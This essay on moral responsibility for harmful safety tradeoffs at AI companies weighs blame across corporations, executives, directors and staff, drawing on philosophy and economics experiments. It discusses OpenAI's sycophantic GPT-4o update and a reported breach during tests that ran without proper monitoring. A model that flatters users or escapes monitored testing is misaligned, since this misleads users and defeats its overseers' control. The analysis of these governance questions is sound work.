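The philosopher Frank Hindriks doubts that the members in such examples are as innocent as they look. In *Corporate Responsibility and Judgment Aggregation* (2009), he finds the argument inconclusive because it pays too little attention to how we judge individuals, and in particular to whether they assessed the relevant reasons badly. Suppose that, in the example, the only real problem was the testing. Ben and Carla both judged the testing adequate, and their votes carried the one mistaken condition. They opposed the launch, but because of dangers that turned out not to exist. If they were careless in judging the testing, they are to blame for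 that mistake. Asha judged the testing correctly and has a much better excuse.

The same reasoning applies to the other conditions, so whenever the committee wrongly accepts any condition, at least two of its members have made that mistake. "I would have refused to ship" is therefore a weaker defence than it seems. It matters more whether each reviewer looked properly at the evidence.

But Ben and Carla may have studied the testing carefully and made a reasonable mistake. Szigeti argues in *Are Individualist Accounts of Collective Responsibility Morally Deficient?* that there is still no deficit of responsibility in such a case. Either culpable people caused the harm and we can blame them, or nobody did anything culpable and the harm was a misfortune, which may call for compensation but not blame.

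*Against Corporate Responsibility* (2024) also challenges the claim that the members lacked control, on the grounds that people can vote strategically. Ben thought testing was adequate, but if he had voted that it wasn't, the condition would have failed by two votes to one and the launch would have stopped. Asha and Carla could each have stopped it in a similar way. Each of them therefore had a veto, provided they knew how the others would vote and were willing to misreport their own opinion.

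When the company asks a reviewer for her honest expert opinion, she has some reason not to fake one, and she may not know what the others will say, especially if the votes are months apart. But she can truthfully say, "I've answered your three questions, and I still don't think we should ship this." In a committee of three, saying this would probably reveal the problem. The dilemma provides a much better excuse in an organisation so large that nobody can see how the separate judgements fit together.

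A more general objection is that Pettit treats blame as a quantity that must be fully assigned. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, argue that a bad event does not create a fixed amount of responsibility to hand out, so the idea of a shortfall is confused. They also find the incentive argument unconvincing, because people who set up a company to escape blame are to blame for doing so.

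They are right that a shortfall proves nothing by itself. If lightning kills someone, the lack of a culprit gives us no reason to find one. But Pettit also argues, without relying on a shortfall, that a company is fit for blame in the same way as a person if it can judge its options and act on its judgement. The reply about incentives also applies only to people who plan the evasion. Most companies that divide responsibility do it for ordinary reasons, such as having too much work for one team.

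Bhargava and Velasquez would resist the direct argument too. They hold that even a company with all the capacities of a moral agent need not be to blame for a particular act, because it acts only through other agents. They argue that the company has an excuse if the people who brought the act about are morally responsible for it, and that it isn't necessarily responsible even if none of them is. The claim about excuses seems too strong. When one person persuades another to commit a crime, we can blame both, and a company whose bonuses reward haste seems similar to the persuader. But we would still have to decide whether the bonuses belong to the company or to the people who designed them, which is the original question.

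### How decent people can make up a reckless company

Few companies make decisions by voting on conditions, as the group in the discursive dilemma does. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, describes more ordinary ways a company can act against the wishes of almost everyone in it.

The post begins with a deliberately crude example in which a company must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world and a certain loss of 20% of its market share. In purely financial terms, the end of the world is no worse for the company than bankruptcy, since it can't lose more than everything. A 10% chance of losing everything costs less on average than a certain loss of a fifth, so a company that cared only about money would risk destroying the world. Its employees would presumably rather not, but the post describes several mechanisms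 that could lead them to go along with it anyway.

Selective hiring is one way a company can end up with staff who sincerely underestimate a risk, without asking anyone to lie. Suppose the true risk is 10% and applicants' estimates are spread evenly between 0% and 20%, so that their average is correct. If only those whose estimates are below 5% will take the job, the average estimate among the staff will be 2.5%, a quarter of the true figure.

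Information can also be divided among teams. If recognising a danger requires three facts, and three teams that rarely talk each know one of them, nobody recognises the danger. The company can also replace people who object. Each employee can see that if she refuses and loses her job, somebody more compliant will do the work, so refusing seems pointless unless she can coordinate with the others. The post adds that the company loses time and skill when it replaces people, and it advises employees not to comply with things they oppose.

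None of this requires anyone to intend harm. Companies copy structures that have worked for their competitors, and a structure can spread because it is profitable, even if nobody notices that it also keeps pieces of bad news apart. The post lists these mechanisms to prove that they are possible, and leaves open how much each matters in practice.

In a reply, an OpenAI employee who posts as leogao guessed that selective hiring was "very real", because many people who worry about human extinction refuse to join OpenAI and others leave from stress. He estimated that the vast majority of his colleagues did not take extinction risk seriously. He also confirmed that people justify their work by saying that somebody else would do it if they didn't.

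But he doubted that the company was deliberately compartmentalizing much information. Teams in a growing company stop talking to one another unless someone works hard to prevent it, he wrote, and OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year he had been there. He also thought that people were rarely fired for caring about extinction risk, and that most of those who left had felt sidelined. Another commenter answered that if a company's signals put off cautious applicants and its cautious employees feel sidelined, the result is much the same as filtering them out.

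This is one person's impression, and it concerns human extinction more than risks such as bad advice to a distressed user. It also dates from before OpenAI dismissed the three safety staff who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. But it comes from inside the company and is not especially flattering to either side, so it is more useful than most speculation about what AI companies are like.

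Another reply to the post describes employees who know their company takes risks and think it should. They believe that a more reckless rival would take over if their company failed, and that keeping it in front therefore makes the world safer. This may sometimes be true, but the commenter found it worrying that people at so many AI companies believe it about their own.

These mechanisms explain how a company can be reckless even though hardly any of its staff are, which removes one common reason for thinking that the blame must belong to bad individuals. But they don't show that the company is an agent. When a badly designed road junction causes deaths year after year, we blame the people who could have redesigned it rather than the junction. To show that the company itself is blameworthy, we still need something like French's or Pettit's argument.

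### Is there really an agent there?

Manuel Velasquez, the best-known critic of that step, argues in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003) that a core argument for separate corporate agents rests on an elementary mistake. The mistake derives from the fallacy of division, which is the assumption that whatever is true of a whole must be true of its parts. A heap of sand can weigh a tonne although no grain in it does, and nobody concludes that something besides the grains accounts for the weight. Someone who forgets that a whole can differ from its parts in this way may notice that a committee decided to ship although no member did, and then look for an extra agent that made the decision.

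Velasquez also argues that when we say a company "intended" something, we mean only an "as-if" intention. Sometimes we are describing the company's behaviour, as when we say that a thermostat is trying to keep the room warm. At other times we are prescribing how to treat the company, for instance as though it had meant to do what its officers did. He thinks the company doesn't literally intend anything in either case, and that individual members are always causally responsible for what a company does.

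That last claim can be true without settling who is to blame. The parent in the medicine case was also a cause of the child's death, and so was the manager's summary. If the individuals who caused the harm have good excuses, a defender of corporate blame can agree with Velasquez about causation and still ask whether the company has an excuse too.

In *Re-bunking corporate agency*, Kendy Hess (2023) answers the charge that the corporate agent is an illusion. She defends a "holist" position, according to which a company is a material thing made up of its members in their working relations. She argues that it is a real object even though it is scattered across many places and depends on people choosing to take part. She also denies that her view counts the same intentions twice, once in the members and again in the company.

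The committee of reviewers supports the view that a company can be an agent in its own right. The committee judged in favour of shipping although none of its members did, so its judgement can't be a second count of theirs. It is also more than an average or a total, because the committee will rely on it next month, defend it to a customer and act on it. But the people who do these things are human beings who know what they are doing, and a sceptic can describe the whole process without mentioning any further agent. The facts about who did what seem to be the same on both descriptions, which is a large part of why the dispute has lasted so long.

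The philosopher David Rönnegard has a simpler argument against blaming the company, based on autonomy. He argues that moral agents must be able to form their own intentions and act on them, but a company gets all its intentions from its members. If the directors want it to give safety less priority, it will, and it has no way to object.

Directors, unlike brain cells, have plans of their own and can refuse to cooperate, which weakens the reply that human beings depend on their brain cells just as completely. A better reply is that companies often resist their members. Contracts, earlier commitments and established procedures stop new executives from doing what they want, and changing course may take them years. Companies therefore seem to have some independence from any particular person, although not from all their members together.

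### Which group is the agent?

Some sceptics accept that groups can be agents but deny that the group that acted is ever a whole large company. In Volkswagen's emissions fraud, for example, engineers working under the company's managers built software that made its diesel cars appear cleaner during official tests. The people who fitted windscreens or cooked lunch knew nothing about it. If "Volkswagen" refers only to the managers and engineers involved, blaming Volkswagen adds nothing once we have blamed that group. If it refers to everyone who works there, most members of the supposed agent took no part in the fraud.

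Pettit ties the rest of the staff to the decision by saying that they commit themselves to standing behind those who speak for the company. But most employees agree to something much narrower, such as doing their own jobs in return for pay. They have hardly authorised a fraud that their managers deliberately hid from them. Following the managers' instructions is not enough to make employees members either, since outside contractors follow those instructions too.

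French and Hess could answer that a company is an organised structure, not just a list of employees, and that not every part of an agent has to take part in everything the agent does. When someone signs a dishonest contract, we blame the whole person, although their feet had nothing to do with it. The comparison is imperfect because canteen staff, unlike feet, might mind being included in the blame. This matters most when people treat employees as tainted or punish the company in ways that hurt them.

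Treating only smaller groups within a company as agents also brings back the problem that led people to blame companies. Suppose a testing team, a monitoring team and an executive committee are three separate agents. If each acted sensibly on what it knew, and the disaster happened because they didn't share information, then none of the three is clearly at fault. We would have to blame whoever was supposed to make sure they communicated, or something larger that includes all three.

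### Can a company deserve anger if it feels nothing?

Blaming someone normally involves anger or resentment as well as a judgment that they are at fault, and it calls for guilt in return. After BP's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, killing eleven workers and causing the oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, people in New Orleans were furious. Shoemaker, who lived there, recalls that they couldn't find anything to be angry *at*. Many protested at BP petrol stations, but BP had sold its stations years earlier, so the boycotts mostly hurt independent owners.

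Given List and Pettit's arguments, companies look capable of blameworthy acts, but they seem to lack what would make them fitting targets of angry blame. Shoemaker calls this a paradox. He focuses on the "pure case", in which a company does wrong by acting on a decision that no individual endorsed or is to blame for. There is no paradox when we shout at a chief executive instead, because a chief executive is a human being who can feel ashamed.

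The philosopher Michael McKenna is extremely sceptical that companies are proper targets of resentment. He compares blame to a conversation. In his view, resentment expresses a demand for good will, and a responsible agent must be able to understand that demand and answer it, perhaps with guilt. He thinks that understanding it takes emotional capacities, so only a being that can resent others is a proper target of resentment. Amy Sepinwall, a scholar of business ethics and law, likewise argues that companies can't be proper targets of blame because they have no capacity for emotion. On these accounts, we can still require BP to pay for the damage, but that is different from blaming it.

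The most daring of three replies comes from Rich (2016), who argues in *The Moral Agency of Corporations and its Implications for Criminal Law Theory* that corporations are emotional entities. Björnsson and Hess make a more modest claim, which Shoemaker discusses at length. They say that companies can have the functional equivalent of guilt and indignation, meaning states that play the same role. An indignant person believes that somebody has done wrong, keeps their attention on it and is motivated to respond. A company can recognise its own wrongdoing, keep returning to it and change what it does as a result. They argue that a company that does all this has what moral responsibility requires, even if it has no conscious experience.

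The remaining reply, made in *Corporate Moral Credit*, is that a company can show direct moral concern through its decision procedures, without emotion or consciousness. A company would show such concern if its procedures always stopped a launch when there was a credible risk to children, but would show that it lacked this concern if they counted the same risk only when it threatened sales.

*Zombies Incorporated* challenges ambitious accounts of corporate agency by asking whether we would owe companies anything if they had minds and something like guilt. We owe ordinary agents a certain kind of moral concern, but it seems absurd to owe it to a company, or to think that we wrong a company for its own sake when we dissolve it. Defenders can reply that companies are unusual agents, able to do wrong but not to be wronged in that way. This position is coherent, but it makes companies less like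 persons than some of them would like.

Shoemaker's own solution is that responsibility comes in more than one form, and an agent can have one without having them all. This seems the most sensible way to settle the dispute about feeling. We can judge that a company acted wrongly, require it to give its reasons, and expect it to change, all without supposing that it suffers when we criticise it. But we can't expect our anger to hurt it, so if we want blame to be painful, we need to find a person who deserves it.

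### What the view implies for OpenAI

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is probably the best example of a fault that belongs to OpenAI as a company. OpenAI may have written "we decided" to protect individuals, but the phrase may also be accurate. The company followed its normal launch procedure, in which good numbers outweighed the testers' vague doubts, so on French's account the launch was clearly the company's act.

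OpenAI also fits Pettit's conditions well. The choice affected hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI had published rules against sycophancy and had researchers working on emotional reliance, so it could judge the risk. It also had enough control to begin reversing the update within days. But none of the tests it chose measured sycophancy. By the standard in *Corporate Moral Credit*, that gap is a lack of concern, even if everyone who worked on the update cared about its users.

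Somebody chose those tests, as an individualist would point out, but the choice probably took years and involved many people, some of whom may have left. Several of them probably did their part reasonably well. Blaming the company makes most sense in cases like this, where the fault is a pattern that lasted longer than any one person's involvement.

The Hugging Face breach has a similar pattern, with much more serious warnings. The leaders of the July response had not heard what other staff had noticed in May and June. Divided information explains this better than the discursive dilemma, because nothing suggests that the staff all opposed the restart and were overruled by their own procedure. It also looks more like leogao's description of teams that drift apart than like a plan to withhold information from anyone. OpenAI had the evidence in the sense that its employees had it between them,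 but no one on the response team had put it together.

It is doubtful that OpenAI therefore *knew* of the danger. A company can use what its staff know only if somebody passes it on, whereas a person can at least try to remember where they read something. It is safer to say that OpenAI should have known, since it could have collected these reports and had good reason to watch its tests closely. That would be culpable ignorance, which is enough for blame.

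We can use the idea of functional guilt to assess OpenAI's response. A company can easily say sorry, so the two-week pause in some of its training is stronger evidence of guilt than its admissions. The promised rules on who can stop a training run will be stronger evidence still if they ever delay a launch that OpenAI badly wants. If they don't, Velasquez's description of a company that only behaves as if it were sorry will look right.

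Blaming the company adds the least when the record points to particular people. If Altman overruled safety staff in 2024, as the Raines allege, then the launch was still OpenAI's act, but we can blame him without first settling whether groups have minds. The same is true of the executives who reportedly responded to a warning about monitoring by insisting on speed. They had read the emails and had the authority to act on them.

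## The view that blame falls on executives and directors

People who put most of the blame for harmful safety tradeoffs on leaders start with executives who heard a warning and overrode it, then extend the argument to leaders who knew or did less.

They argue that engineers and testers can object, but usually only executives can delay a launch. Executives also set the deadlines that shorten testing, and they choose what to reward. If the medicine company pays a bonus for launching on time and nothing for finding a dangerous dose, its staff will soon learn to put the launch date first. Staff also send their warnings to leaders, who can act on them. So leaders come closer than anyone else to having both the control and the knowledge that blame requires.

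Leaders at AI companies sometimes stop work. OpenAI reports in *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman signed in November 2026, that it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and that this somewhat weakened its competitive position.

Leaders also tend to gain from the risks they take. Someone who profits from a danger that other people bear has little claim to leniency, though leaders can be to blame even if they gain nothing. The amount they gain varies, though. Altman told a US Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, so any motive he had for taking such risks would have to be something other than the value of his own shares, such as influence or winning.

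### Three things a leader can do wrong

A leader can make a bad decision. Suppose the medicine company's chief executive had read the testers' full report and launched anyway because a rival was close. She would have weighed a known risk against a known benefit and got the balance wrong. Such a mistake can be hard to prove because reasonable people disagree about how much risk a useful product justifies.

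A leader who overrides a warning without answering it commits a separate wrong, even if the decision itself was defensible. A leader could answer the testers by saying "We'll switch off questions about children's doses until you've finished" or "You tested an old version." "We have to launch this month" is not an answer, because it would be equally true whatever the testers had found. If a leader would have given the same reply to any warning, the warning played no part in the decision.

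The remaining wrong is to build an organisation in which warnings don't reach its leaders. A leader who does this may never make a bad decision about a particular danger, because she never hears of one. She might make the testers report to a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date, or let it be known that people who raise problems don't get promoted. Such choices are harder to connect with a particular death, but a leader has years to notice and correct them, and can't use the pressure of launch week as an excuse.

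Reorganisations are difficult to judge from outside. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI says the team remains. Even if the report is right, moving people to other teams isn't wrong in itself. It would matter whether somebody still had the job of taking bad findings to the executives.

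### What delegation does to blame

Executives often leave the harmful choice to somebody else. Economists have used laboratory games played for small sums to study how this affects people's behaviour and the blame they receive.

*Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which some players repeatedly decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. A player could therefore keep more of the money without personally refusing to share it.

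In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) studied whom people punish. They put students in Zurich into groups of four. One player, called the dictator, could split 20 points fairly, with 5 for everyone, or unfairly, with 9 each for himself and a second player and 1 each for the other two. He could also leave the choice to the second player, who stood to gain just as much from the unfair split. One of the two potential losers could then give up a point to deduct up to seven points from the others. In another version, the dictator could leave the choice to a computerised die with a 40% chance of producing the unfair split.

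| What happened | Average points taken from the dictator | Average points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator chose the unfair split | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The dictator delegated and the second player chose the unfair split | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The dictator delegated and the second player chose the fair split | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| The dictator used the die and it chose the unfair split | 2.98 | 0.68 |
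| The dictator used the die and it chose the fair split | 0.56 | 0.27 |

Delegating cut a dictator's punishment by more than two thirds. Dictators seem to have expected this, since 17% delegated when nobody could punish them, compared with 56% when somebody could. In a ten-round version, the share who delegated rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second, and the losers did not come to punish them more for it.

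The dictators deserved some of this leniency. About 40% of the delegates chose the unfair split, so a dictator who delegated exposed the others to roughly that risk, which is less bad than choosing the unfair split outright. But he could have removed the risk by choosing the fair split, and his delegate knew nothing that he didn't.

Bartling and Fischbacher propose measuring each player's share of responsibility by how much he raised the probability of the unfair result. Their baseline is what players in that position typically do. The dictators in the main experiment left the others with a 39% chance of an unfair result on average, so one who delegated raised the chance by only about one percentage point, which gives him about 2% of the responsibility. If the baseline is instead the fair split he could have chosen, he raised the chance from zero to 40% and his delegate raised it from 40%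 to certainty, so his share is 40%. The losers directed about a quarter of their punishment at him, which is between the two shares.

Bartling and Fischbacher designed their measure to predict punishment, and it does so better than the rival theories they tested. The fair split is a better starting point for judging what someone deserves, because an executive shouldn't be able to reduce her blame by showing that most executives behave about as badly.

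Some of the leniency has no such justification. Bartling and Fischbacher describe an experiment by Coffman in which a player could take all the money, leaving an intermediary with nothing to pass on to the recipient. Observers punished this player less than one who had simply kept the money. Since the intermediary had no choice to make, involving one changed only the appearance of responsibility.

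The participants were anonymous students playing for a few francs, and chief executives of AI companies attract far more attention. But the dictators in Zurich had less influence over their delegates than an executive has. They couldn't choose the delegate, set a deadline, offer a bonus or take the decision back. An executive who can do all of this shares much more of the responsibility for what the delegate decides.

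Delegation reduces a leader's blame most when she hands the decision to someone who knows more than she does and gains less from a launch, such as a safety committee that is free to say no, and very little when she hands it to a product manager with a launch bonus. Bhargava and Velasquez point out that a harm doesn't come with a fixed amount of responsibility, so the leader and the manager can both be fully to blame.

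### Knowing, and arranging not to know

Imagine two chief executives of the medicine company. One reads the testers' advice to delay and launches anyway. The other told her managers in the spring that she wanted problems "solved before they reach me", so they send her a one-page report that mentions a rare dosing error, and she approves the launch with a clear conscience.

The executive who shut out warnings never chose to endanger anyone in particular, but she is arguably worse than the one who knew about the danger to children and accepted it. An executive who reads warnings can still be persuaded by the next one, whereas one who has shut them out has accepted every danger her staff might find, without knowing how large any of them is. She has also made her managers do the concealing, so that they will look like the guilty ones if it comes out.

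Her blame depends largely on whether she would have launched anyway if someone had told her. If so, her ignorance made no difference to her conduct and shouldn't reduce her blame. If she would have stopped the launch, she is less callous than the executive who knew, and her fault lies in the instruction she gave in the spring. We can rarely be sure which is true, but her reaction to earlier bad news is decent evidence.

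Her reason for giving the instruction matters too. An executive with twelve teams has to limit what she reads, but doing so to save time is different from doing so to be able to deny knowledge later. A sensible way to tell the two apart is to ask whether she made exceptions, because someone who only wants to save time will still want to hear about a product that might kill a child.

An executive who deliberately avoided learning about a risk so they would be free to launch is about as much to blame as one who knew about it. One who was merely too busy to find out, or who trusted a bad summary, is to blame for a lesser wrong.

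### Directors and the questions they don't ask

Directors mostly fail by omission. They meet from time to time, read what the executives send them and vote on a few large matters. They don't build products, and they usually don't approve individual releases.

Failing to do something counts against a person only if it was their responsibility. A director's main responsibility is to oversee the executives. The medicine company's directors neglected that responsibility when they never asked about testing, whether or not the law would punish them.

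Each director can say that one vote couldn't have stopped the launch. That may be a fair defence of how they voted, but it doesn't excuse their silence, because a director can ask a question without majority support. If one of them had asked what the testers recommended, the manager would have had to either pass on the advice to delay or lie to the board. Either response would have changed who is to blame, and passing on the advice might have saved the child.

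A board can have full legal authority over a company and still be unable to enforce its decisions. The board of OpenAI's non-profit parent had such authority in November 2023. On 17 November, four of its six members dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him then left the board.

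One of the three, Helen Toner, said on a podcast in 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had more than once given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI replied that an outside law firm had reviewed the dismissal and concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused it.

If Toner is right, those directors can hardly be blamed for failing to examine ChatGPT before it came out, although a board can insist on hearing about launches in advance. Their defeat also gives later directors a partial excuse for not dismissing a popular chief executive, but not for failing to ask about safety, which demands much less of them.

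### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's governing bodies can do

OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, two weeks after the release of GPT-4o, and Altman sat on it until that September. Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee has belonged to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company and can appoint and remove its directors. Under the terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

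Because this veto is real, the committee's members are easier to blame than ordinary directors. They are few, safety is their specific task, and nobody can say the decision belonged to someone else. The foundation's wider oversight is less independent than it sounds, because when the new structure began, every foundation director except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board.

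Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, has no veto over releases. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, but its shares otherwise carry no vote on general stockholder matters. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on those matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Anthropic filed the statement in October 2026, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company went public the following month.

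The Trust's power over the board has limits. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, one designated director among the Trust's four is subject to a check. If the Trust names that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to an employee vote. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them.

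Vacancies can further weaken the Trust's control of the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong author loops (2026), pointed out in October 2026 that one of the Trust's four board seats had been empty since May. That left the Trust with three of six directors instead of a majority, and under the rules at the time the chief executive could break a tie. The trustees could have filled the seat, so they would have deserved some of the blame if a risky decision had passed on the chief executive's tie-breaking vote in those months.

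It's less clear what the trustees can know. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that they advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, and loops found that the company must notify them before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, goes further, saying the Trust can block important decisions. On loops's reading, it could do so only through the directors it appoints.

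The Trust had four trustees in late October: one who works in global health, one who works in national security, a physicist, and Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Kahn notes that a fifth trustee had left in August to become an Anthropic executive, which is not improper but doesn't help the Trust look independent.

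If Anthropic made a harmful safety tradeoff, blame would fall on its executives and directors before its trustees. The board has its own safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former chief financial officer of Microsoft. The trustees would be to blame mainly if they had kept directors who they knew were ignoring serious dangers.

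### Hindsight, bad reports and shareholders

Leaders often complain that people judge them by results. They say companies make hundreds of risky decisions, most of which turn out well, and critics examine only the ones that don't. The players in Zurich did judge by results. A dictator who rolled the die lost 2.98 points if the outcome was unfair and 0.56 if it was fair, although he had done the same thing in both cases.

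The complaint about hindsight is justified, so a decision should be judged by what the leader knew or could easily have found out at the time. This standard isn't always more lenient. A chief executive who ignored a serious warning is equally to blame for ignoring it whether or not the product went on to kill someone. The complaint is also weak when the leader had the warning in writing before the harm happened.

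A better defence is that nobody can run a large company without trusting summaries from subordinates. A chief executive who believes a manager's convincing lie has a good excuse, but the excuse is weaker if she just wasn't curious. Anyone who reads "rare dosing error" should ask how rare the error was and how large the dose was. A leader can also read one of the twelve reports in full each month, or talk to the testers without their manager in the room.

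Outside assessors can give leaders a second source of information about safety. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot OpenAI has begun, in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. This helps directors only if the findings reach them without passing through the executives they are supposed to oversee. If directors do receive the findings, their later claims of ignorance will be less believable.

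Executives and directors also say that they owe a duty to shareholders, who want growth, but a duty to look after some people's money doesn't morally entitle anyone to endanger others. An investment adviser, for example, couldn't defend a fraud by saying that it made his clients richer.

The excuse is weaker still at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh the public good alongside shareholders' interests. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted by the Associated Press in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), illustrates the difference with the sale of Twitter, whose directors would have breached their duties by refusing Elon Musk's very high offer, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum. The benefit corporation form is meant to free directors from having to accept such an offer. OpenAI's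 agreement with Delaware goes further and bars the company's directors from considering shareholders' financial interests when deciding on safety and security. In 2024, before the restructuring, OpenAI warned investors that its mission took precedence over profit.

None of this ensures that directors will use their freedom well. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Anthropic writes in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its corporate form permits directors to balance public interests against profit but doesn't make them directly accountable to anyone except stockholders. The permission matters for blame because directors who were free to put safety first can't say that the law made them do otherwise.

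### When a leader is a scapegoat

Blaming leaders becomes scapegoating when one person takes the blame for other people's faults as well as their own. Companies sometimes pay someone to take the blame. Bartling and Fischbacher quote a consultancy that offered interim executives who would make unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent leaders could take over "untainted". A board can do something similar by approving a reckless release date and later dismissing the chief executive for meeting it.

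A famous chief executive is especially likely to be blamed, because people already have opinions about him and may not know the name of anyone else at the company. Dismissing him can also be popular with those who remain, because it suggests that the danger is gone. If the bonuses and reporting lines stay the same, his successor will probably make the same mistakes.

This is a reason to be specific about what a leader did. It is usually scapegoating to say that a chief executive "caused" everything that went wrong at his company. If he dismissed a request for more testing without giving a reason, critics can say so without scapegoating him, and they can still ask who set the date and why the directors were silent. In the delegation experiments, blame mostly shifted from the person who delegated a decision to the person who received it, so a company's junior staff may need protection from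 scapegoating more than its leaders do.

### The leaders in the two OpenAI cases

The Raines allege that Altman both made a bad decision about GPT-4o and overrode a warning. If he refused a request for more testing in order to launch ahead of Google, his blame depends a lot on whether he addressed the safety staff's concern. Telling them that a week was enough for their planned tests might have been a mistake, but it would have addressed the concern, while citing the date of Google's presentation would not. The exchange remains an allegation, and OpenAI denies causing Adam Raine's death.

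The leaders' main failing in the April 2025 update was running a launch process in which testers' vague doubts could hardly ever outweigh good metrics.

In the Hugging Face case, the executives who answered the two employees' emails are the most open to blame, if the New York Times report is accurate. They seem to have given a reply that would have fitted any warning. The employees complained that nobody was monitoring the tests properly, and the executives did not address this by saying that the tests had to move fast. An executive who had argued that the containment was strong enough without monitors would have been wrong, but much less blameworthy.

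The leaders who restarted the tests in July have a better excuse, because the June finding had not reached them. Whoever designed the reporting lines bears some of the blame for that. Altman's reported distance from security decisions isn't enough to show that he arranged not to know, because leaving security to a president and a chief information security officer is ordinary delegation to people who should know more about it. That delegation would look different if he had heard that staff were worried about monitoring and chosen not to find out more, but nothing on the public record shows that he did.

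The directors are the hardest to judge. The committee's clearest power is to halt a release, but OpenAI had no plans to release the model that did most of the damage, so the committee might never have had a chance to use its veto. Still, a director could have asked about the tests without having any power to stop them. If one had asked at any time before the breach whether the monitors were running, an honest answer would have been no.

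## The view that engineers and other staff share the blame

People who blame staff accuse them of complicity, which means knowingly contributing to a wrong that others carry out. Staff often know more about a danger than the people in charge. At least two OpenAI employees, for example, had emailed executives about poor monitoring months before the breach, and could have told the directors about it. Executives also can't test or release anything unless engineers, testers and office staff turn up for work, and people who blame staff add that nobody forced them to take the job.

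### Taking part without making a difference

An engineer at a large company can nearly always say that the product would have launched without her. Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law, argues in *Complicity* (2000) that this is a poor excuse. His best-known example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945, which killed about 25,000 people. So many aircraft took part that the city would still have burned if any one of them had been absent. If each airman were responsible only for the difference he made, no one would be responsible for the destruction.

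Kutz focuses instead on each person's intentions. Someone has a participatory intention if she intends to do her part in something a group is doing together. If the group does wrong, she is accountable for it because she took part, even if the result would have been the same without her. She need not want the result, since a navigator might have hated the raid on Dresden and still plotted the course as his part of it.

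Kutz's principle fits an AI launch fairly well. The engineers who prepare the medicine assistant for release intend to do their part in releasing it, and the release exposes children to dangerous doses. But the airmen knew they were bombing a city, whereas most of the engineers thought they were launching something useful. The principle even covers the person who runs the payroll, because she also intends to do her part in the company's business. Kutz accepts that people at the edge of a group are less accountable than those at the centre. To say how much less, we need to consider more than whether someone took part.

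### How central, how knowing, how willing

Chiara Lepora, a doctor who has worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the political philosopher Robert Goodin offer a way to measure complicity in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They ask how bad the main wrong was, how much the person contributed to it, how responsible she was for her own contribution, and how far she shared the wrongdoers' purpose. Her contribution is larger if the plan depended on it or if she helped to draw up the plan. She is more responsible if she acted freely and knew what she was contributing to. They combine the factors like this:

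Blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Nobody can put exact numbers into this formula. But because responsibility appears in both terms, a person who could not have known what was going on gets no blame, however much she contributed. Someone who knew and approved gets some blame even if her contribution was tiny.

The table applies these factors to four employees of the medicine company: the engineer and the tester from the story, a safety researcher who built a filter that catches some of the dangerous doses, and an office worker who runs the payroll.

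| Role | How central | How knowing | How far she shared the purpose | Blame for the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who ships the model | High, because the launch needed her work | Knew that testing had been cut short, but not about the doses | Wanted the launch and didn't care about the shortcut | Some, and more if she could easily have read the test results |
| Tester who raised doubts and stayed | Low, because she advised against the launch | Knew almost everything | Not at all | Little or none |
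| Safety researcher | Medium, because the filter made the product safer and the launch easier to approve | Knew what the filter would miss | Wanted a launch, but a safe one | Little, unless she let others exaggerate what the filter could do |
| Office worker | Very low | Knew nothing | Wanted the company to do well | None |

The tester deserves little blame for what she did up to the launch, but the child died two months later. During those two months she could see that the company had released the product without the delay she had asked for and had left questions about children's doses switched on. If she never asked what had happened to her advice, that was a more serious fault than anything she did before the launch.

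The on-call staff at OpenAI who let the test continue on 27 June resemble the engineer, because they were close to the decision but may not have understood what they saw. The expert testers who found the April 2025 update slightly off resemble the tester, but their warning was much vaguer.

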